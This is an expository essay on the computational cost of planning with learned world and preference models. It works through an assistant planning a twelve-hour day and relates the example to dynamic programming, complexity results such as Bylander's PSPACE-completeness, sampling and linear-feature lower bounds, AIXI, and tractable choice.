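# The computational cost of planning with a learned model of preferences

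## The planning problem and its parts

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out in advance what they would lead to. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, compares it with two other ways for a machine to choose its next action. A programmer can write the responses by hand, as with a robot that backs up whenever it comes too close to a wall, or the machine can learn them by trial and error or from examples. A planner instead computes its action from a model of the situation, the available actions and the goal. This helps in situations no programmer foresaw, but working out the action takes computation.

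A planner also needs a standard for comparing outcomes. In chess, the rules provide one. For an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, the standard is what that person would prefer, which is hard to write down, so engineers train a model to estimate it. The planner then has two learned parts, a world model that predicts what follows from an action in a given state, and a preference model that scores outcomes, or whole sequences of events, by how much the person would prefer them. Machine-learning papers usually call the preference model a reward model.

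Suppose an assistant plans one person's day as 12 successive decisions, one an hour from eight in the morning. Each decision has 10 options, such as answering mail, visiting a client, buying groceries, going to the gym or resting. Suppose also that simulating and scoring one complete day takes one millisecond. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and the example ignores the fact that some options rule out others in real calendars.

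A state is a description of the situation that suffices to predict what comes next. In this example, it includes the hour, where the person is, which errands are done and how tired the person is. An action is one of the ten options. The number of options at each step is the branching factor, and the number of steps that a plan looks ahead is its horizon, so the assistant faces a branching factor of 10 and a horizon of 12. A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. If every action had a single predictable result, the best plan would do as well as the best policy. When results are uncertain, a policy can do better because its actions can depend on what has happened. For example, if the client cancels at one o'clock, a plan still includes the two o'clock visit, but a policy can give a different action for that state.

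### Scoring one plan and finding the best

Write $s_0$ for the state in the morning, $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ for the actions over a horizon of $H$ steps, $T$ for the world model and $U$ for the preference model. The task is to find

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_{H-1}, s_H)\,\big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability under the world model, and $\arg\max$ means the action sequence that makes this average largest. Many systems use a narrower version in which $U$ is a sum of scores for single steps, as in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025).

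Scoring one plan takes little computation. The computer runs the world model once per step and applies the preference model to the result, so scoring a day twice as long takes about twice as much. Finding the best plan is harder, because one plan's score need not be related to another's. If $U$ can be any function, any day the search skips may be the one the person would have liked most.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) combined all these parts to control a simulated racing car. They trained a world model on 600 recorded drives and a preference model on a person's judgments of short clips. On the track, the planner ran 15 candidate sequences of 15 actions through the world model and added up the predicted scores for each sequence. The car carried out the first four actions of the best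 sequence, and then the planner started again from the car's new state. This scheme is called model predictive control, and it closes much of the performance gap between a fixed plan and a policy.

The researchers used only fifteen candidate plans to suit their computing resources. They chose sensible manoeuvres: driving straight, moving forward while turning, braking, and some two-stage mixtures. The car followed the best of these fifteen, which was not guaranteed to be the best possible plan. A planner can check every plan if there are few enough options. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) describes a robot with a small library of $K$ movements whose planner enumerates all $K^T$ sequences over a horizon of $T$.

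The cost of choosing a plan by simulation comes to roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx N \times m \times (c_{\text{sim}} + k \times c_{\text{score}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of plans examined, $c_{\text{sim}}$ the cost of simulating one, and $c_{\text{score}}$ the cost of scoring one. Uncertainty enters through $m$ and $k$. If the world is partly random, each plan needs $m$ simulated futures for a usable average, and if several preference models fit the evidence about the person, the planner may have to score every future under $k$ of them. The assistant's millisecond assumes that $m$ and $k$ are both one. Doubling either of them at most doubles the bill, while one more decision in the day multiplies the number of possible plans by ten.

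The sum leaves out training the two models, which is done once, beforehand. For a harder version of the racing game, training the world model took 42 hours on a computing cluster. The sum also leaves out errors in the world model, which extra simulations don't correct because they only average over chance. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recorded drives from 600 to 25, the world model could barely reproduce turns, yet the car still drove surprisingly well. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. These results come from one simple game, and the researchers found that the version with potholes and other cars needed more recordings.

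### Where the preference scores come from

The usual method follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network scores every step, and the sum of a clip's scores is its total, $R$. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 over clip 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, so equal totals mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the network to make the person's choices as probable as possible. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison and between 30 minutes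 and 5 hours on a whole task. The preference model for a racing car took 500 comparisons, about an hour of one person's time.

A hand-written goal is a formula that a programmer picks. *LaLa-World* (2026), for instance, scores a robot's action sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final state and a goal state. This is fine for moving a cup to a given spot, but it is much less clear what formula describes a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simple approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person only has to recognise good behaviour, not define or demonstrate it.

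The resulting scores are estimates, and only the differences between them are meaningful, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Adding 100 to every clip's total changes no predicted choice. A score of 70 for a day therefore does not mean that the person is 70% satisfied with it. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and that a single number captures them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these assumptions often fail in practice.

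Summing the rewards of each step may be the wrong way to score a clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. The sum favours the first clip because the scrape loses points and the impending crash has not yet done so, but most people would presumably favour the second. They propose scoring clips by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. In a grid-world game, regret predicted people's actual choices better than the sum did. Computing regret requires knowing the best action, so fitting this kind of preference model already involves solving or approximating a planning problem.

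### States, values and the Bellman equation

The standard mathematical model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ for the score of that step, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later scores count for less, and a probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the next score depend only on the present state and action. If a skipped lunch makes the person irritable at six, the state at six has to record the skipped lunch. Adding recent history to the state in this way can nearly always restore the Markov property, but it creates many more states.

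The value function $V^*(s)$ is the expected total score obtainable from state $s$ onwards, given the best possible choices from there. It obeys a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V^*(s')\,\big].$$

The value of a state is the score of the best next step plus the value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible results. There is no reason to discount over a single day, so $\gamma = 1$. The recursion ends because the state includes the hour and the value after the last decision is zero.

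Suppose it is six in the evening and only two options are worth considering. Going to the gym scores 2 immediately. There is a 0.8 probability that the gym is open and the rest of the evening is worth 5, and a 0.2 probability that it is closed and the rest is worth 1. The expected total for the gym is 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. Going home scores 1 immediately and always leads to an evening worth 4, for a total of 5. The value of the six o'clock state is therefore 6.2, and the best policy maps that state to "gym". A planner can use this value when making the five o'clock decision instead of recalculating the rest of the evening.

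Dynamic programming works from the last hour back to the first, so the computer works out the best continuation from each state only once. This replaces one choice among whole-day plans with a choice among ten options in each state. How much computation this saves, if any, depends on the number of states.

### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with $n$, the size of the problem's description. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of $n$ bounds the number of steps. With $n^2$ steps, for example, doubling $n$ quadruples the work. Growth is exponential if adding one to $n$ multiplies the work by a constant factor, as with $2^n$ steps, where the factor is two. From here on, "tractable" describes a problem that can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

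The measured cost depends on how the problem is described. If the description lists every state of a Markov decision process, dynamic programming runs in time polynomial in the length of the list. But people usually describe a day by variables, such as whether the shopping is done and whether the client is in town, and each combination of their values is a state. Geffner calculates that 30 yes-or-no variables make 1,073,741,824 states and that 100 make more than $10^{30}$. At ten million states a second, generating every state for 100 variables would take about $4 \times 10^{15}$ years.

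Three classes of problems recur in the theory, and they are easiest to define for yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a day that scores at least 90?"

P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Deciding whether any plan for the day reaches a given score is such a problem if the world is predictable and the world model and preference model both run fast, because a computer can check a plan by simulating it and reading its score. Whether finding the best plan is harder than scoring one is thus a case of the open question of whether P and NP are the same.

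PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Trying every day in turn only requires storing the current plan and the best so far. PSPACE also includes problems whose solutions are too long to check quickly. For example, the shortest solution of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, so even replaying it takes exponential time.

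Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, though nearly all specialists expect they do. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. According to Geffner, planning is NP-hard even in its simplest form, with a fully known state and predictable actions. So unless P equals NP, no planning method can always be both correct and fast.

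The complexity classes describe how the worst cases grow, so they don't show how hard it is to plan a single day of 12 decisions, which is one finite problem. Geffner concludes that no planner can be efficient on every problem from every domain, but that one planner may still handle an unlimited number of problems that are not worst cases.

### Computing an action or evaluating a learned function

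So far the planner has run a new search through the world model for every decision. The alternative is to train a function beforehand that takes the state and returns an action directly. Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network, by trial and error, to collect high predicted scores while people compared clips. Once trained, it needed only one evaluation per step. Kazantzidis and colleagues could have trained such a network inside their simulator but decided against it, because it would have taken additional training time and planning tended to work efficiently in practice.

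Training moves computation from the moment of decision to an earlier time, which is known as amortization. It also ties the result to the scores used during training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* stresses that a planner can keep its world model and optimise for a different reward function without any adaptation. If the person gives up the gym, the planning assistant needs only a new preference model, whereas a function trained on the old scores keeps returning "gym" at six o'clock until someone retrains it.

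## Why checking every plan costs too much

The assistant picks one of 10 options 12 times in a row, so there are $10^{12}$ possible plans for the day. Simulating and scoring all of them at one millisecond each would take $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years.

Faster hardware only slightly increases the number of decisions the assistant can plan. With $b$ options at each of $H$ steps there are $b^H$ plans, so with ten options a step, a computer ten times faster can handle only one more decision in the same time. A million computers working in parallel would check the whole list in 17 minutes. But if the person wants the day planned in half-hour steps, there are 24 decisions and $10^{24}$ plans, and the same million computers would need about 32 million years. Reducing the number of options helps more. With three options an hour there are only 531,441 possible days, and one computer can check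 them in nine minutes. But somebody would have to know which seven options to drop at each hour, and a careless choice may remove the best day.

### Working backwards from the evening

Exhaustive search repeats a lot of work. Suppose the person answers mail and then buys groceries, or does them in the opposite order, and either way is at home at ten o'clock, equally tired. Both mornings lead to the same state, so the best way to spend the rest of the day is the same. Exhaustive search still runs through all ten billion continuations twice. Dynamic programming avoids this repetition by finding the best continuation once and storing it.

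Suppose there are 1,000 possible states at each hour and a day's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. Working back from the last decision, the computer tries the ten options in each state and stores the best one with its value. This takes 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 step evaluations, or two minutes at a millisecond each. Two minutes is an overestimate, because the millisecond was the time needed to score a whole day, not a single step. The stored table is also a complete policy, so if the client cancels at one o'clock, it already contains the best action for the new state.

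If actions have uncertain results, each evaluation has to average over the states that might follow. With 1,000 states this means at most 1,000 multiplications and additions, which a computer does quickly.

The calculation assumes that the score is a sum over steps and that the list of states is short. The first assumption fails if the person cares about the day as a whole, for instance about its variety.

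### How the states multiply

Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so the example's 1,000 states correspond to a world that about ten such variables describe. Every further variable doubles the number of states and therefore the computing time:

| Yes-or-no variables | States at each hour | Time for dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 35 hours |
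| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 4 years |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 33 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 4,200 years |

At 33 variables, filling in the whole table takes as long as checking every plan. That is a small number for a real day, since fifteen errands that may or may not be done, ten people who may or may not be free, and a few facts about the weather, the car and the fridge already come close to it.

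A planner that uses dynamic programming can skip states the person can't reach. If each decision has ten options and actions have predictable results, there are at most ten reachable states after one decision and a hundred after two, but up to 100 billion after eleven. How much work dynamic programming saves depends on how often different choices in the morning lead to the same state in the afternoon, and it saves almost none if they rarely do.

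This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Bellman pointed it out in 1957, and it is still a practical limit. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists who use exact dynamic programming have to choose small problems or find ways to reduce big ones to small ones. In the survey's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat methods that learn from samples when the exact calculation was possible. So the problem with dynamic programming is the amount of computation it needs, and people with enough computing power have little reason to use another method.

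### Planning is hard even for the simplest preferences

Dynamic programming works through a long list of states. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed why a method that works directly from the short description is also unlikely to avoid the high computational cost in general.

STRIPS, which dates from 1971, is a language for describing planning problems. A problem consists of a list of yes-or-no conditions, a starting state, a list of actions and a set of goals. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it has any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. "Buy groceries" might require "at the shop" and make "groceries bought" true and "cash in wallet" false. Nothing is random or hidden, and the preferences take their simplest form, because a plan either reaches the goals or doesn't. The descriptions are also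 short. Describing a puzzle about restacking $b$ blocks takes $b^2+b$ conditions and $b^3-b^2$ actions, so ten blocks need 110 conditions and 900 actions.

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goals is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PSPACE into it.

The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can establish that a plan exists without storing the whole plan, which may be far too long to write down. A problem with $n$ conditions has $2^n$ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than $2^n$ steps. To find out whether some plan of at most $N$ steps leads from state $S_1$ to state $S_2$, the computer tries every possible midpoint $S_3$ and checks whether $N/2$ steps suffice from $S_1$ to $S_3$ and again from $S_3$ to $S_2$. It checks each half in the same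 way, and after about $n$ halvings only single steps remain, which are easy to check. The two halves can use the same memory one after the other, so the computer stores only a few states for each halving. The running time is enormous, but the memory grows only polynomially in $n$.

The translation in the other direction uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time, and follows fixed rules about what to write, where to move and which internal state to enter. Bylander represented the machine's situation as conditions, such as "position 5 holds the symbol x" and "the head is at position 5 in internal state q". Each rule, at each position on the tape, becomes three actions. The first gathers the facts that trigger the rule, the second changes the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is "the machine accepts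 its input". A plan that reaches this goal exists exactly when the machine accepts, because a plan can make progress only by carrying out the machine's steps in order. The number of actions is proportional to the number of rules times the length of the tape, so the translation stays short. A fast general planner could therefore quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

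Planning is hard even when the actions are simple, since no action in the translation has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander also found that only severe restrictions make planning easier. If actions can never make a condition false, a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, but the problem is still NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in NP. It can be solved in polynomial time if every action has a single postcondition and no precondition requires that something be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks puzzle meets both restrictions, and a planner can always solve it by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up.

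These results are about finding some plan, and finding the shortest one can be harder. If actions have no preconditions, finding a plan takes polynomial time, but deciding whether there is one of a given length is NP-complete once actions can have two postconditions. An assistant that looks for the best day faces this harder kind of problem.

Bylander guessed that planning would be easier than PSPACE-complete if every action had one postcondition and at most a fixed number of preconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) disproves this by showing that two preconditions are enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete. The exact difficulty with one precondition and one postcondition is still unknown.

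The proof relies on plans of astronomical length, but the assistant's plan has only 12 steps. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) addresses short plans by treating plan length as a separate quantity. Ideally, an algorithm's running time would be some function of the plan's length multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size, $n$, such as $2^{12} \times n^2$. The paper proves that STRIPS planning is complete for a class called W[2], and specialists expect that no W[2]-complete problem has such an algorithm. If they are right, the power of $n$ has to grow with the plan's length, much as it does when a planner tries every sequence.

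### Sampling possible futures

When actions have random outcomes, a planner might not have to consider every state that could follow an action. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) assumes only that the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a score and a randomly drawn next state. A learned world model can serve as the simulator.

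The algorithm finds a single action for the present state. It tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator, which gives $kC$ possible next states, and repeats this from each of them to a depth of $H$ steps. Then it works back up the tree. It assigns the states at the bottom a value of zero. At each state above them, it averages the results of the $C$ samples for each action and keeps the highest average. At the top, it returns the action with the highest estimate.

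Kearns and colleagues proved that this gives nearly optimal decisions with a number of samples $C$ that doesn't depend on how many states exist, so the algorithm works even if there are infinitely many. The samples may give a very poor picture of which states can follow an action, but the planner only needs a good estimate of their average value. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

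The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the tree, $(kC)^H$. A smaller permitted error $\varepsilon$ requires more samples and greater depth, so the running time grows roughly as the number of actions divided by the error, raised to a power proportional to the horizon. With ten options and only five samples of each, looking three hours ahead takes about 128,000 simulator calls, or two minutes at a millisecond per call. Looking 12 hours ahead takes more than $2 \times 10^{20}$ calls, or 7.7 billion years. The proof requires far more than five samples. If the discount factor is 0.9, there are ten actions and the permitted error is a tenth of the largest possible value, the formulas in the theorem give a depth of 79 steps and about 59 billion samples of each action. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, and nobody would use these values as settings.

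The planner can reduce this computation in several ways. When later scores count for less, errors deep in the tree matter less, so the planner can take fewer samples there. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. The planner can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth. If only a few states are reachable, the tree then stays small and the method resembles dynamic programming. Or the planner can stop early and use an estimate of the remaining value at the bottom of the tree instead of zero. A learned value function can provide this estimate.

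None of this removes the exponential growth in general. The proof uses a tree in which each decision has two options and every step leads to a new state, so $H$ decisions give $2^H$ possible endings. One ending, chosen at random, has a reward, and all the others score zero. A planner that can only query the simulator needs a number of calls proportional to $2^H$ to find the rewarded ending. For the assistant, this would be a person who loves exactly one of the $10^{12}$ possible days and is indifferent between all the others. The planner would try half of the days, on average, before finding that one.

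Unlike Bylander's theorem, this bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. The planner lacks information, and unlimited computing power between calls would not supply it. The bound also applies to planners that only need to find a nearly optimal plan.

### When the planner knows which features matter

In the tree with one hidden reward, knowing the score of one ending doesn't help predict the others. Real problems usually provide more information, and researchers have long tried to use it by describing states with features. For the assistant, these might be the number of errands left, the distance from home, the hours until bedtime and how tired the person is. They hope that the value of an action in a state is a weighted sum of such features.

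Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, examined a strong form of this assumption. (MDP is the usual abbreviation for Markov decision process.) Let $q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total score from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The planner receives $d$ features $\varphi(s,a)$ for every state and action, with a guarantee that

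$$q^*(s,a) = \varphi_1(s,a)\,\theta_1 + \dots + \varphi_d(s,a)\,\theta_d$$

holds exactly, with the same weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$ everywhere. Only the weights are unknown. With 20 features, a planner that had these 20 numbers could work out the best action in any state by computing ten sums. It is natural to think that finding 20 numbers must be easy. If somebody supplied the true values of 20 sufficiently different state-action pairs, the planner could get the weights by solving 20 linear equations.

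But the simulator returns only the score of one step and the next state, not the true value. The true value of visiting the client at nine o'clock includes the best possible use of the rest of the day, so the planner would have to solve most of the original problem to measure it. The last decision is an exception because nothing follows it, so its true value is its own score. Since the weights are the same at every hour, the planner could try to learn them from that decision.

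Weisz and colleagues built problems in which this fails as well. In a space with $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Each state offers one action for each of these nearly perpendicular directions, and the secret weights point along one of them. The matching action is the best, and the others all have almost the same value, so trying a wrong one reveals almost nothing about which is right. At the last step, the right action's advantage is exponentially small and is hidden by random noise in the scores. The advantage grows towards the start of the problem, where choosing well matters most, but values are also hardest to measure there.

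The result is that any planner that is reliably near-optimal on all such problems needs at least

$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big)$$

queries to the simulator, where $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to, for large values". The number is exponential in the number of features or in the horizon, whichever gives the smaller figure.

Planning becomes tractable under stronger assumptions. Polynomially many queries are enough if the value of every policy, good or bad, is linear in the features. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that when transitions and scores are both deterministic, a planner need make at most $d$ poor choices, however long it plays. Designers of an assistant can't count on either condition.

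The 2020 construction has exponentially many actions, while the assistant has ten. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) later gave an algorithm, TensorPlan, for problems with few actions in which the best value of each state is linear in the features. TensorPlan keeps a set of weights that are still possible and picks the ones with the highest predicted total score. It then uses the simulator to test whether these weights describe the value of an actual policy. If they pass, their prediction is roughly right, and because it was the highest one left, the resulting policy is close to the best. Each failed test rules out part of the set, and without noise there are at most about $d^A$ failures, where $A$ is the number of actions.

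The number of queries is then polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $\delta$ is the permitted loss. For a fixed number of actions, this is polynomial in everything else, so it counts as tractable. But the bound is of little use to the assistant. With 20 features, 12 steps and a permitted loss of one point, $(dH/\delta)^A$ is $240^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is much larger than the number of plans.

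The number of actions must also stay small. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that planning again takes exponential computation once there are about $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ actions. For $d = 10{,}000$ features and a horizon of $H = 100$, this formula gives ten, but the theorem describes growth for large $d$ and $H$ and doesn't settle any particular case. It holds even if every action has a predictable next state and only the scores are random. Splitting each choice among many actions into a series of yes-or-no choices doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the half-made choices become states too, and the old features may not describe their values.

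A small change in the guarantee can greatly change how many queries a planner needs. Suppose the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in features that the planner gets in advance. Polynomially many queries are then enough for any number of actions if the linearity holds for all states, including those the agent can never reach, but the number can be exponential if it holds only for the reachable ones.

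All these bounds count simulator queries and leave out the computation between them. For TensorPlan, it is an open question whether that computation is polynomial. Research on learning often leaves out the computation needed for planning. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching* that an agent can learn a certain kind of world model efficiently. They assume that the agent can call a planner that finds the best policy under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. Their guarantee limits how much score the agent loses while it learns, but it does not cover the computation needed to run the planner.

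### AIXI, or planning over every possible world

Exhaustive planning has a theoretical limit in AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI has no world model of its own. It takes every program that could be producing its observations as a candidate world and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler worlds count for more. At step $k$, with a horizon that ends at step $m$, it chooses

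$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $e_t$ is what the agent perceives at step $t$, including a reward $r_t$, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs the program $q$ on the agent's actions. The alternating maxima and sums perform the same calculation as dynamic programming, choosing the best action at each step and averaging over what might happen next. But two different histories may be evidence for different worlds, so the agent can't treat them as the same state, and dynamic programming loses its main advantage. The innermost sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs run forever without producing the next output.

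Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. The method keeps only programs that it can formally prove never overestimate, using proofs up to some maximum length. It then follows the program with the highest estimate. Each decision takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps. At $l = 100$ bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, there are more than $10^{30}$ programs to run.

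AIXI*tl*'s computation time grows exponentially with program length instead of with the horizon. It also assumes preferences are given, since it receives a numerical reward with every observation.

### The objection from real problems

The proofs of these results use cases designed to be hard, such as simulating a Turing machine, which planning a person's day does not involve. People's preferences also presumably vary more smoothly than the ones in the tree with a single hidden reward. Someone who loves a day with the gym at six will probably also like the same day with the gym at five. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that planning systems succeed in many domains despite Bylander's theorem, and reports Bylander's own explanation that successful systems rely on analysis and algorithms specific to their domain. Many standard test problems for planners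 are also easier than PSPACE-complete problems.

The average planning problem may also be easier than the worst case. Bylander noted that NP-complete problems seem to be hard only in narrow ranges, and he cited his other work, in which most randomly generated planning problems of certain kinds could be solved efficiently. But random problems aren't a sample of the problems people have, so this is weak evidence about how hard an assistant's planning would be.

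The objection is right that a worst-case result such as Bylander's doesn't show that planning a person's day is hard or that an assistant's plans will be bad, although people often draw those conclusions.

The objection is weaker as a reason for confidence, because a planner gains from structure only if its designer has identified it and chosen a method that uses it. The three cases that Bylander found to be polynomial seem to need different algorithms. The results on linear features also show that even a strong, exactly true regularity may not be enough, since some planners that are given one still need exponentially many queries. A designer who knows only that an assistant's problem "has structure" has much less information than those planners.

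A planner also can't rely on discovering the structure as it searches. In the tree with one hidden reward, a planner that has checked half of the endings has found only zeros. It would have found the same in a tree with no reward, so it can't determine whether stopping would mean missing the only reward. A real planner that stops early may well have found an excellent day, but without knowing something about how the scores of different days are related, it has no basis for estimating how much better the best day is. The fifteen candidate manoeuvres in the racing experiment worked because people who understood driving had picked them.

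Some of the structure that helps the assistant is in the world, where most errands don't affect each other, and some is in the preferences. The two-minute calculation required a plan's score to be the sum of its hourly scores. Engineers can build a preference model that adds scores this way, as Christiano and colleagues did when they summed the scores of single steps, but the person's actual preferences may not work like that.

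## How the form of the preferences changes the cost

We assume for now that the preference model is exactly right and that the person's preferences don't conflict. The amount of computation needed to find the best day still depends on how the score combines the parts of the day.

Planning takes the least computation when the score is a sum of 12 terms, one per hour, and no hour affects the options or results of another. The assistant then picks the best of ten options at each hour, which takes 120 evaluations instead of $10^{12}$. In a real day, one hour does affect another, since someone who takes the nine o'clock train to the coast can't visit a client in town at ten. If the score is still a sum and there are 1,000 possible states at each hour, dynamic programming finds the best plan in two minutes.

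### Scores that depend on earlier events

Suppose the person likes variety, and a day earns an extra point for every different kind of activity in it. Going to the gym at six is then worth more if the person didn't go at noon, so the state has to record whether they did. With ten activities, the state has to record ten yes-or-no facts, so each of the 1,000 states splits into 1,024. The score is again a sum over steps, because each activity earns its extra point at the step where it first occurs. But the calculation now takes 12 × 1,024,000 × 10, or about 123 million, evaluations. At a millisecond each, that takes about 34 hours, which is longer than the day being planned.

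The cost depends on how much of the past affects the score:

| What the planner must remember besides the state | Planning time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 minutes |
| The previous activity | 20 minutes |
| The number of hours worked so far | 24 minutes |
| Which of ten activities have already occurred | 34 hours |
| The exact order of all earlier activities | 32 years, as with checking every plan |

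A designer can sometimes replace a memory that takes a lot of computation with one that takes less. Planning with a score that only penalises doing the same thing twice in a row takes 20 minutes, and that score may serve someone who likes variety nearly as well.

### Which preferences allow quick and consistent choices

Economists call splitting a large decision into parts and deciding each part without regard to the others "choice bracketing". *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that an agent with limited computation must do something like this for its choices to be consistent.

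In Camara's model, an agent picks one option from each of $n$ menus of $k$ options, and any combination of picks is allowed. Every option is a lottery, and the same chance event can affect several of them. Twelve menus of ten options contain only 120 lotteries but allow $10^{12}$ combinations. The agent counts as rational if its choices always maximise the expected value of a single continuous utility function.

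The tractability axiom requires a single algorithm that computes the agent's choice from every menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This is a weak requirement, since it permits algorithms that would be far too slow in practice. It also restricts only the pattern of choices across all menus, because an algorithm could store the right answer for any one menu.

Camara first considers agents that treat the $n$ results as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different shares. If P is not equal to NP, a rational and tractable agent of this kind must have a utility function of the form

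$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Such an agent behaves exactly as if it made each choice separately. For an investor who cares only about total income, this means being indifferent to risk.

One of Camara's examples shows how making choices separately can give a worse result. Someone can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so two fruits are worth no more than one. For each of two fruits, the person chooses whether to receive it if one coin flip lands heads or if it lands tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a fruit. But each fruit has a 50% chance either way, so a person who decides on each separately may pick heads for both and get nothing half the time.

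With many fruits and many chance events, this coordination becomes as hard as MAX 2-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to satisfy as many conditions such as "A is true or B is false" as possible. Camara turns each condition into an equally likely event and each variable into a choice between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery. Each lottery pays out in the events whose conditions it satisfies. The expected utility is then the share of conditions satisfied, so an agent that could always maximise it in polynomial time could also solve the puzzle in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP. The full proof gives a similar translation for every utility function that treats the results as interchangeable and is not a sum.

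If the results are not interchangeable, a tractable agent can still account for some connections between choices. It can decide small groups of choices together, such as cereal and milk. If the assistant's day splits into four independent three-hour blocks, it compares 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 block plans. If one choice affects all the others, an agent can plan the others separately for each option. For example, someone can work out which clothes to buy in each possible city before deciding where to live. If the eight o'clock decision is the only link between the hours, the assistant evaluates 10 options for each of the 11 other hours under each of the 10 eight o'clock options, which takes 10 × 11 × 10 = 1,100 evaluations. Camara calls the general method dynamic choice bracketing.

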